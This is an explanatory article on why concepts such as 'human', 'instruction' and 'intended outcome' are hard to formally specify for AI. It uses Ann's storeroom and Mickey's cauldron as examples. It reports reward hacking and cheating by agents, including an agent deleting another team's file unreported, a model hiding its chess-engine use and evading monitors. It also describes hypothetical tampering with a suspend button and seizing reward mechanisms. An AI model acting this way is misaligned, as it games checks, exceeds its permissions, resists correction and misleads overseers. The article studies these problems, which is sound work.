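# Formal definitions of human concepts for AI: why "human", "instruction" and "intended outcome" are hard to specify precisely

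## What it means to define a concept for a machine

People can usually use words such as "human", "instruction" and "intended outcome" without defining them exactly, but a computer program needs something more definite. A formal definition is a statement in mathematics or code that determines, for every case its language can describe, whether or how far a concept applies. For example, a number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. Nobody has written a formal definition of "human" that would work in all the situations a capable AI system could meet or produce. Researchers in computer science and philosophy have tried several ways of writing such definitions and several ways of doing without them.

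The question took its present form in the mid-2010s at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) asked how to build an AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify beneficial goals formally, and how to make sure the AI cooperates while its programmers correct their mistakes. They wanted a formal approach because a system smarter than its programmers will find plans they never thought of, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour later. But they doubted that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. In an abstract included in MIRI's *New report* (2015), Soares described the worry that a superintelligent machine "will act as programmed"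 and that its programming could fit human intentions poorly.

In 2026 companies govern their deployed models mainly through training and principles written in ordinary language, such as the constitution that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models and the guidance in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Formal definitions still matter in theoretical proposals and in systems that engineers prove correct. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2026), describes the product of formal methods as "mathematical proof that a system's behaviour is confined to its specification". A specification here means any formula, set of examples or text that defines what counts as success for a system or what it is forbidden to do.

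### A language, a rule and a system that uses the rule

Any formal definition for a machine to act on has three parts: a language for describing situations, a rule in that language, and a system that uses the rule. All three work well in chess. The language describes which piece stands on which square, whose turn it is, and the facts about earlier moves that affect which moves are legal, such as whether a pawn has just advanced two squares. The rule for checkmate is that the player to move is in check and has no legal move. The system is a chess program that searches for moves leading to positions that satisfy the rule. The language includes every fact needed to tell whether a position is checkmate.

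Outside games, the language used to define a concept usually leaves things out. Soares and Fallenstein describe an experiment, published by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm (a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection) had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm produced a design that used circuit-board tracks as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of the board with only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that design. A rule about those features alone could not have forbidden it either, because they did not include radio waves from nearby computers.

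A rule's effect also depends on the system that uses it. Take the rule "no loose object lies inside this storeroom". An optimiser, which searches possible actions for the one that scores best, will consider any action that makes the rule true, including burning the contents. A learner could train on the rule's labels for a thousand photographs and form its own rule, which may differ from the original on photographs unlike those. A proof checker only checks a plan it is given, using an accompanying proof to confirm that the plan leaves the room empty in every situation the language can describe. It would accept a plan to burn the contents if burning them leaves the room empty in all those situations.

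*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model supplies the language for writing the specification, and the verifier certifies that what the AI does satisfies it. One of the paper's examples is the requirement that an AI never take an action that may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. This becomes a usable specification only once somebody has formally defined both "harm" and "cause". The paper cites theoretical proposals for defining each, but says that neither is easy to formalise in general.

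### Terms for describing the machine's side

A *world model* is an AI's internal representation of its surroundings, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. A household robot's world model might predict that a glass will break if the robot pushes it off the table. Yu (2026) points out in *Towards Safe World Models* that even when predictions are good, errors in evaluation or execution can produce unsafe decisions. A model could also predict the path of every object in a building without identifying any of them as the person whose instructions count. Some current theoretical work therefore aims for more than accuracy. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), for example, proposes that agents learn models that people can also analyse formally.

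A world model's *ontology* is the set of kinds of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. One model may describe a gemstone as carbon atoms and the bonds between them, and another as protons, neutrons and electrons.

A *utility function* gives each possible outcome a number, which the AI tries to make large. For a machine that is to produce diamond, the number could be the count of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When outcomes are uncertain, the machine weights each outcome's utility u(o) by its probability given the action a, and picks the action with the highest total:

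expected utility of a = Σ P(o | a) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

If one action yields 100 units of diamond for certain and another has a 50% chance of yielding 300, the machine chooses the second because its expected yield is higher, at 150 units.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the record. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount.

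A *simplicity prior* is a rule that gives hypotheses with shorter programs higher initial probability, commonly in proportion to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for hypothesis h. A hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits shorter than a rival's is initially 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 described an idealised predictor that sees one bit at a time from an unknown environment. Every environment that a program could compute is a candidate, shorter programs start with more weight, and candidates lose weight when they predict badly. This theory of prediction is very general, but it is hard to use for defining a concept because the winning hypothesis can be any program, and programs do not come with variables labelled "person" or "promise".

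### The test case: Ann's instruction

Suppose Ann runs a small office with the help of an AI system. At nine o'clock she phoned it and told it to clear the storeroom by Friday. Someone now asks the system to carry out the instruction Ann gave this morning. A human colleague would understand this request at once, but a formal version of it needs three definitions.

One of the definitions has to specify which thing in the system's world model is Ann. The model may contain a body at a certain desk, a voice on a phone line, an email account and a line in the payroll file. Usually these all correspond to the same person, so any of them would identify her. But if somebody borrows her phone or a program imitates her voice, the voice on the line isn't hers. If the model describes the world as particles, it also needs a rule that groups some of them into a body.

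The request also needs a definition of what counts as Ann's instruction. By noon she has spoken or sent thousands of words. She has read a recipe aloud, forwarded a supplier's email full of commands, joked that someone should set fire to the storeroom, and remarked that the archive boxes are fine where they are. Grammar does little to identify the instructions among these, since the recipe's commands instruct nobody, while the remark about the boxes is a statement that changes what the system should do.

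An empty storeroom satisfies her words but may not be the outcome she intended. She presumably wants the contents to end up somewhere sensible and would be furious to lose the tax records. She has never considered whether the shelves on the wall count as contents, so on that point there may be no intention for a definition to capture. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) suspects that intention "may not lend itself to clean formal specification". He gives the example of a system whose task is to cure cancer without harming the patient. That goal doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. The obvious fix, "cure cancer without doing anything bad", relies on shared human knowledge that the machine would already need to have.

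Getting one definition right does little to help with the others. A system that identifies Ann perfectly may still mistake the joke for an order, and a system with an excellent account of intentions will serve the wrong person if it misidentifies Ann.

### Defining, conveying and acting on a concept

Discussions of this subject often conflate defining a concept, conveying it to a machine, and making the machine act on it. Defining a concept, in the strict sense, means stating necessary and sufficient conditions, which every instance meets and nothing else does. Conveying it means getting the concept into the machine by any method that works. Making the machine act on the concept is a further step.

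Kaj Sotala, a research associate at MIRI, distinguished defining a concept from conveying it in a paper for a 2015 workshop. In the abstract, reproduced in MIRI's *New paper*, he argues that fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights cannot have an explicit formal definition, but that an AI must still acquire them if it is to behave as people want. He suggests looking at how people acquire them, because if the human brain generates its concepts from a fairly small set of rules and mechanisms, an AI built on similar ones might arrive at similar concepts. The standard comparison is with recognising cats. Soares and Fallenstein call it implausibly difficult to program a rule that finds cats in images, yet programmers can build a system that learns to find them.

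A trained cat recogniser is itself code, and it returns an answer for every image, so in a loose sense it is a formal definition of something. But it lacks a set of conditions that a person chose and can inspect. Its makers know how it did on the images they tried, and have to guess how it would do on others.

An AI could explain perfectly what Ann meant and then do something else, if the part of it that selects actions doesn't use that knowledge. Soares compares this to people learning that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still using contraceptives. Dalrymple and colleagues raise a related worry about training: a system that people reward through their feedback may do best by seizing control of the reward mechanism, even if the people described their goal correctly. When a model explains an instruction well, that is therefore good evidence that its makers have conveyed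 the concept, but much weaker evidence about what the model will do.

### Ordinary cases and cases the AI brings about

A definition has to be right both in ordinary cases and in unusual ones that the AI itself may bring about. If a definition of "human" excludes people with artificial hips, someone will soon notice and fix it. In the unusual cases, nobody may notice an error in time. Stuart Armstrong, who researches how to extend concepts to new situations, describes the range of difficulty in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A car in a slightly different colour is trivially still a car, but for extreme changes of ontology, he says it is "really not clear what to do".

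A definition needs to give correct answers even about situations that have never occurred, because a working AI changes its surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles safely, after which human drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The million miles are then evidence about driving conditions that no longer exist. They advise assuming that such shifts will happen.

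Optimisation makes a rule's errors much more harmful. Suppose a rule misjudges one plan in ten thousand. Someone who picks plans at random will seldom pick a misjudged one. An optimiser that picks the highest-rated of a million plans will consider about a hundred misjudged ones, and if the rule overrates even one of these enough to beat the best sound plan, the optimiser will pick a bad plan despite the low error rate.

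Soares examines Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a recogniser of positive human emotions from faces, voices and body language, then have an AI act to produce many of them. The recogniser would do well in ordinary life, where nearly everything that looks like a happy person is a happy person, about two metres tall and of full moral worth. But the goal rewards only the number of happy-looking things, regardless of their size or moral worth. The AI could produce the most by making each one as small and easy to make as possible, so the best solution by this measure is a vast number of tiny animatronic dolls. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that an optimiser whose objective covers only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

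An unusual case can also arise when only the machine's model of the world changes. Soares imagines that the diamond-making system starts with a model of physics made of atoms, then learns a better one made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Using its old rule for counting carbon atoms, the system may find none in the new model, even though the diamonds still exist. Every outcome in that model would then score the same, and the system's choices would depend on the tiny remaining probability that the old physics was right.

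How much this matters depends on the system that uses the rule. A mail filter can tolerate errors on unusual messages because it does not search for messages that produce them. Soares mentions a system that optimises less hard as a promising idea outside the scope of his paper. A proof checker has a different weakness, because its guarantee holds only relative to the world model and does not cover situations the model omits. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to include all potential future effects of the AI that bear on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. That might be manageable for a storeroom, but it is extremely difficult for a system that acts in the wider world.

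## Defining a concept by explicit criteria

The most direct way to define a concept is to list conditions and require a thing to meet all of them. Mathematicians define "prime number" this way, and legislators define "minor" as a person under eighteen. For "human", "instruction" and "intended outcome", the obvious lists of conditions classify most ordinary cases correctly, but each misclassifies some cases that are easy to find.

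### "Human"

A first criterion, from biology, is that a thing is human if its DNA matches a reference human genome closely enough. Any two people share about 99.9% of the letters in their DNA, while a person and a chimpanzee share about 98.8% where the two genomes line up. A threshold of 99.5% would therefore separate living people from all other living animals. But a fresh corpse would also meet the criterion, and so would HeLa cells, which laboratories around the world grow and which descend from a tumour sampled from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. The criterion is also useless for counting people, because identical twins share one genome and a single adult body contains trillions of cells that meet it. A machine that had to make the number of humans as large as possible could therefore raise its count far more by growing vats of cultured cells than by helping people have children.

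Adding "living organism" to the definition excludes the corpse and the cell cultures, but "living" and "organism" then need definitions too. Under the model law that most US states have adopted, a person is dead once circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or once all functions of the brain have. A body on a ventilator can be dead by this standard while its heart beats and its wounds heal. An embryo is a living organism with human DNA, but people disagree about whether it is a human being in the sense that matters morally, and a formal definition has to either include or exclude it.

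Appearance is a much older criterion. In an ancient story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes the Cynic brought a plucked chicken to the lecture room. The words "with broad flat nails" were then added to the definition. Requiring speech would also exclude the chicken, but it would exclude newborn babies and people in comas too. It would also include software, because a generated face and voice on a video call can match a person's in everything a camera and microphone pick up.

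Defining "human" by descent avoids these problems but requires a starting point. Suppose x is human exactly when both of x's parents are human. To apply this rule to Ann, a machine has to check her parents, then her grandparents, and so on without end. The rule is consistent with all her ancestors being human, back to the first creatures that had two parents, but also with nothing ever having been human. Evolution doesn't supply a starting point, because every generation closely resembled its parents.

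A programmer could stipulate that everyone alive on 1 January 2026 is human, and so is anyone with a parent who counts as human. This is probably the best of the explicit definitions, since it correctly includes babies and people in comas and excludes plucked chickens. But it still counts people as human after they die, and it leaves "parent" undefined for a clone or for a program made by copying a person's brain. The machine would also have to find eight billion particular individuals in its world model.

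### "Instruction"

A simple definition of "Ann's instructions" is "any text that arrives through her account". A machine can check this exactly, which is an advantage over any definition that mentions her intentions.

The definition covers messages typed by anyone who uses Ann's keyboard while she is at lunch. It also covers text she only quotes. If she forwards a supplier's email that contains the line "send all the boxes to our depot by Thursday", that line counts as an instruction, though she may only have wanted a second opinion on it. (Language models that read emails and web pages have the same difficulty telling commands from other text.) The definition also covers messages the AI writes itself. If the system can send messages from Ann's account and is scored on how many of her instructions it carries out, it can get the highest score by sending itself thousands of easy ones.

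It would help if Ann digitally signed each instruction with a secret key and the system ignored everything else. That would exclude the colleague at the keyboard, and also the AI as long as it cannot get the key. But a signature only proves that somebody with the key approved the text. A thief could have used it, or Ann could have signed under pressure. The stricter definition also misses Ann's actual instruction, which she gave in an unsigned phone call at nine o'clock.

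### "Intended outcome": the cauldron

Nate Soares worked through a small example of an outcome in a talk at Google, which appears in edited form as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares imagines that Mickey does this by writing a program with a scoring function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, and 0 if it is empty.

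The program then picks an action with a high expected score. In the film, the broom keeps fetching water until the workshop floods, and Soares considers this fairly realistic.

The broom has reason to keep fetching water even though the score can never exceed 1 and water beyond full adds nothing to it. This is because the broom maximises its expected score and can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. Suppose it puts the probability at 99.9%, for an expected score of 0.999. One more bucket might raise that to 0.9995 by guarding against a leak or the possibility that "full" means slightly above the brim. The function has no penalty for fetching another bucket, so even this tiny gain makes fetching it better than stopping.

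Mickey cares about much more than the water, and Soares lists some of the missing terms: −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, "and a whole lot more". With the flood penalty, the extra bucket's gain of 0.0005 makes it worth fetching only if its chance of causing a flood is less than 1 in 20,000 (0.0005 ÷ 10 = 0.00005). The penalty deters the broom from risking a flood, but the list doesn't mention the village well, so the broom would drain it for the smallest gain in probability.

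The penalty for deaths causes other problems. Carrying water up a busy staircase might have a two-in-a-million chance of killing somebody, which would lower the broom's expected score by 2 points, twice the value of a full cauldron. The broom would therefore leave the cauldron empty. The penalty also applies to every death, whatever its cause. If the broom could reduce the risk of a fatal accident in the workshop by 1 in 100,000, its expected score would rise by 10 points, so its best plan may be to ignore the water and lock everybody out. Mickey presumably wanted to penalise only deaths that the broom causes, but then he needs a formal definition of "cause", which researchers have tried to supply with causal models.

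### How a search makes small errors large

The flooded workshop is an example of a general pattern. On many problems, the highest-scoring solution lies at an extreme of the range of possible solutions, as Arbital's *Edge instantiation* explains (Arbital was an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment).

Suppose a rule scores a million plans for emptying Ann's storeroom from 0 to 100, and gets 99.9% of them right. It misjudges the other 1,000. Say that it scores 500 of those too low. The search passes over them, and Ann loses at most some good ideas. It scores the other 500 too high, but most of these do no damage either, because a terrible plan that gets 40 points when it deserves 5 still won't win. Now let the best correctly scored plan get 90 points, and give each overrated plan an independent 1% chance of getting more than 90. The probability that at least one of them does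 so is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993.

When the same rule scores the plans, someone who picks one at random has a 0.05% chance of getting an overrated plan, while a machine that picks the top-scoring plan has a 99.3% chance.

A limit on the worst error would protect Ann much better than a high average accuracy. If the rule's score is never more than e points away from a plan's true worth, the top-scoring plan is at most 2e points worse than the best one, since the best plan's score can be e too low and the top-scoring plan's score e too high. With errors of at most 3 points, Ann would lose at most 6. But tests on a sample of plans measure average accuracy and give little information about the worst error among unsampled plans.

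*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to maximise points in a boat-racing video game. Human players try to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. In ordinary play, points were a decent measure of racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and hit three targets each time they reappeared, while it crashed into other boats and caught fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

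### Why patches tend to move the problem

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding a machine's bad plan often doesn't work well. If plan X has the highest score and programmers add a penalty for X, the highest-scoring plan may then be X′, the plan most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty.

If the only rule for the storeroom is that it must be empty by Friday, burning the contents scores well because it is quick and cheap. Banning fire leaves other quick and cheap plans, such as tipping everything into a skip. After a ban on destroying or discarding things, the system could pile the boxes in the corridor, and after a ban on blocking corridors, it could give them to passers-by. Each ban removes a plan but not the reason it scored well. With the numbers above, about five of the 500 overrated plans would score over 90, so banning the top one would leave about four.

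Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, saw this happen in the early 1980s, when he used his program Eurisko to design fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep a minimum share of its tonnage out of the battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships as the tenders, so that they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. Lenat won, and the organisers changed the rules. He won again the next year with a fleet designed for the new rules.

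Some patches add a new goal that has loopholes of its own. In the talk that MIRI published, Soares considers giving the broom a suspend button. A full cauldron scores 1 while the button is off, and being suspended scores 1 while it is on. The broom could start a second program that keeps fetching water, then meet a technical definition of "suspended" itself. Even if Mickey closes that loophole, the broom gains by controlling whether anyone presses the button, since one goal will usually be easier to reach than the other. Soares then removes the reason to tamper with the button by adding a constant that makes the best achievable expected score equal in both states. But the broom now acts as if nobody would ever press the button, and would approve a software update that deletes the button's code.

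Developers of current models meet the problem in another form when they penalise cheating that an automated monitor detects during training. The model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses, as Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. Their alternative confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. It prevented even some cheating that the monitors could not detect, though only in small models with simple monitors.

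Patches work when there are few bad plans to find. They may also be more useful as evidence than as rules. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* asks whether an AI could infer from several patches what other restrictions its programmers would want. This approach gives up explicit criteria and treats the patches as examples.

### Why everyday concepts lack sharp criteria

Philosophers studied this difficulty long before anyone tried to program everyday concepts into an AI. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games and ball games have in common. Many involve winning and losing, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. He found overlapping similarities, which he compared to family resemblances, but no feature that all games share.

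Four objects with the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD have a family resemblance. Any two share two features, but no feature belongs to all four. A definition that requires a common feature fails here, but "at least three of A, B, C and D" is formal and fits all four objects. So family resemblance alone doesn't rule out a formal definition. A word like "instruction", which covers orders, polite requests, hints and standing policies, is hard to define this way because nobody has the full list of features or knows where to set the threshold.

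In *Verifiability* (1945), Friedrich Waismann gave a reason to think that no list of criteria would ever be complete. He asked whether a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man but is only a span tall (about 23 centimetres) is a man. Ordinary usage doesn't settle this, because nobody has ever needed to decide. Waismann called this feature of concepts "open texture" and distinguished it from vagueness. People can make a vague word more precise by adding rules, such as how many hairs a bald man may have, but they can't write rules for kinds of case they haven't imagined. Mathematical terms don't have this problem, since the definition of a triangle covers every possible triangle.

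Open texture is a bigger problem for an optimiser than for a dictionary. Waismann had to imagine his tiny man, but a machine that searches for new plans may create cases the definition doesn't settle, such as the tiny smiling dolls that would score highest on Hibbard's emotion recogniser.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to rules. His example, from a 1958 article, is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and that their aims are also partly unsettled. When they banned vehicles, they never decided how much quiet they would give up for the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. Somebody has to decide that when the case comes up, just as somebody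 has to decide whether Ann's wall shelves count as contents.

Lon Fuller, Hart's main critic, replied that even clear cases depend on a rule's purpose. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary criterion, but it's far from obvious that the rule should keep it out.

A council could still define a vehicle as anything with wheels that weighs more than 50 kilograms, and a machine could easily apply that definition. But the definition would also settle many cases the council never thought about, some of them badly. In law, a judge can often correct the bad results afterwards. An optimiser would exploit the definition before anyone noticed, for example by designing motorbikes that weigh 49 kilograms.

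In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, imagines a device that brings about any outcome its user describes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre, and an explosion throws her body clear. Adding conditions would rule out more disasters, but Yudkowsky thinks a full list would have to include more or less everything the man cares about. His paper *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011) argues that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that they have no short description, because evolution gave people many separate desires that no simple principle generates.

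If the shortest correct ranking of outcomes takes a million bits, then every program of a thousand bits must rank some outcomes wrongly. This follows from the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, but the errors could be few or minor. Yudkowsky therefore needs the further claim that leaving out a single component of human values can ruin the result. In his example, an optimiser with every human value except the desire for novelty might replay one excellent experience for ever.

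Both claims are plausible, but they rest on argument rather than measurement. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and nobody has a correct ranking to measure. A long description may still be feasible, since companies routinely train models with many billions of parameters. A short definition might also work if it refers to people and relies on their minds for the detail. Yudkowsky's argument is about everything that people value, so it doesn't settle how much a definition must include for a small job in a quiet workshop.

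### How often current agents exploit the gap

Developers often train and test AI agents against an explicit criterion, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Agents sometimes meet the criterion without doing the job, which is called reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, compares 20 models by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one case,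 an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
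| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best models may be partly luck. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be explained by luck. The rates also depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, and they don't show how often the same agents cheat in everyday work.

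Counting cases of cheating requires a definition of cheating, which is also hard to specify precisely. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor looks for such cases in each model's reasoning and actions, but it misses some, so the institute treats the results as lower bounds. Efroni instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one.

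The wording of the criterion matters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated.

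In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on "your ability to play chess" against a very strong program, and that only a win would score. Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge and reasoning. With this definition, Astra played five games without the engine and lost them all. Simply replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to one game in ten.

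Hoang concludes that the model may have been resolving an ambiguity, and that a fair test of cheating needs a clearly stated rule. This seems partly right, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them among its abilities. But Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt to find the best ones. Brendan Long objects in a comment on the post that a user with a practical task needs to know in advance that the AI will do what they intend. Hoang could find the right words only because he already knew which loophole to close. The samples are also small, and the model still used the engine in three games in ten when a file read "Your own knowledge".

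### Is a complete definition of harm impossible?

In *What is Harm?* (2025), Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that some of these gaps can never be closed. Young offers a theorem that no specification can completely capture harm if harm is "external" to it, meaning that something outside the system determines what is harmful. The theorem compares two quantities from information theory.

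Let O be the true verdict on a case, harmful or harmless. Its entropy H(O) measures how uncertain the verdict is before anyone looks at the case:

H(O) = −Σ p(o) log₂ p(o), summed over the possible verdicts.

H(O) is 1 bit if half of all cases are harmful, and about 0.47 bits if one in ten is. The mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of this uncertainty the specification removes. (The first I is the name of the measure, and the second is the information in the specification.) It equals H(O) − H(O|I), where H(O|I) is the uncertainty that remains once the specification's result is known.

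Young's theorem is that I(O;I) is always strictly less than H(O). The proof sketch starts from the premise that O is external and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. If the specification captured O perfectly, I(O;I) would equal H(O), which would mean that the specification fully determines O. That contradicts the premise, so the inequality must be strict.

The first step assumes what the proof is supposed to show. Suppose a town council sets a speed limit of 30 miles per hour on a road. The council's decision, which is external to any machine, determines who is speeding. Yet a program with accurate speed readings and the rule "speed > 30" gives the correct verdict on every car. If half the cars are speeding, H(O) is 1 bit and the program's verdict removes all of that uncertainty, so I(O;I) is also 1 bit. Information theory guarantees only that I(O;I) is no greater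 than H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification determines the verdict. Harm may well be harder to capture than speeding, but not because it is external.

A weaker result holds when people disagree. Let X be a case, and let O now be the verdict of a randomly chosen person on that case. The output of a rule that uses only X has at most H(O) − H(O|X) bits of mutual information with O, where H(O|X) measures how much people disagree about the same case. If they disagree at all, this limit is below H(O), and Young's strict inequality holds.

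Young's measure of ambiguity, "semantic entropy", applies the entropy formula to the possible meanings of a word. Suppose ten colleagues hear Ann's instruction to clear the storeroom. Seven think she wants the contents moved elsewhere, two think she wants them thrown away, and one thinks she wants the room tidied. The entropy of this 0.7/0.2/0.1 split is

0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits.

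Any single definition of "clear", however carefully written, will agree with at most seven of the ten. But the system works for Ann, so if she had one of these meanings in mind, asking her which one would remove all 1.16 bits of uncertainty. Disagreement is a much bigger problem for a definition that has to suit everyone, such as a definition of harm in a product with millions of users. Young's example is an AI that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even with perfect medical predictions, it wouldn't know whether to minimise total harm or the worst harm to any one person.

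Young also proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, and suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree. In his illustration, a system that captures 0.4 of 0.8 bits has a ratio of one half. But H(O) can be high even when everyone agrees, because harmful and harmless cases are about equally common. A ratio of one half could therefore come from a poor rule or from real disagreement, and a better definition could fix only the poor rule. His practical advice, to build systems that recognise their own uncertainty and act cautiously when it is high, doesn't depend on the theorem.

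### Limited tasks and weak searches

A rough definition may be enough if the task is limited and the search is weak. Suppose Ann's system considers only 100 plans, drawn at random from the million in the earlier example. The chance that these include any overrated plan is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 4.9%, and most overrated plans would still score below a sound one.

*Chaining the evil genie*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that programmers can leave loopholes open as long as each one scores lower than the alternatives. This can work in the cauldron example. If Mickey deducts 0.002 points per bucket, the broom stops once it is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, because it has at most 0.001 points left to gain. Mickey doesn't need to define "flood" or "death". But the deduction only covers buckets that the broom carries itself, so it loses no points if it enchants a second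 broom to carry them.

Soares also favours starting with limited goals, and MIRI's version of his talk lists some of the ideas that would need formal definitions: "mild optimisation" for not trying too hard, "conservatism" for avoiding absurd strategies, and "impact measures" for avoiding large unforeseen consequences. He was not optimistic about the field's progress, and said that even with an arbitrarily large computer he could not build a smarter-than-human system that puts a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects.

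It can also be hard to tell whether a search is weak. A language model may propose just one plan for the storeroom, but its developers may have trained it by scoring a huge number of attempts at other tasks, and that training is a search too. If the scoring rule had loopholes, the model may have learned to use them before Ann asks it for anything.

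## Defining a concept in terms of physics

Physical terms are much more exact than words like "organism" or "vehicle". Chemists, for example, seldom disagree about whether an atom is carbon. A programmer might therefore hope to avoid the gaps in everyday criteria by defining concepts in physical terms, perhaps starting with one far simpler than "human".

Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* poses the test problem of specifying a program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond if it ran on an enormous computer. It defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The score is the total time that all carbon atoms spend bonded this way.

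Programmers can write this definition without knowing what people value, and it seems to leave few loopholes. The machine also has far more computing power than anyone could build. If programmers still can't specify the program, the complexity of human values can't be the only obstacle. In Arbital's easiest version, the machine's processor is sealed off from the rest of the universe, so the machine doesn't have to reason about itself.

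Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two difficulties that remain even then. First, the programmers may not know what the world ultimately consists of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may turn out to consist of something else. Second, programmers who know exactly what a diamond is may still not know how the machine's world model represents one. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what a concept refers to inside a world model whose form the programmers didn't know when they defined the concept.

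### Why AIXI cannot count diamonds

AIXI is an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could compute its surroundings. Each takes AIXI's actions as input and predicts what AIXI will perceive, including a reward signal. AIXI weights these programs as Solomonoff's predictor does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the formal version. The weight that AIXI gives to a series of percepts e after a series of actions a is

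ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(e | a), summed over all hypotheses ν.

AIXI then acts to maximize its expected total reward under this mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that AIXI is not computable, so no computer could run it. It still helps show which problems would remain if computing power were unlimited.

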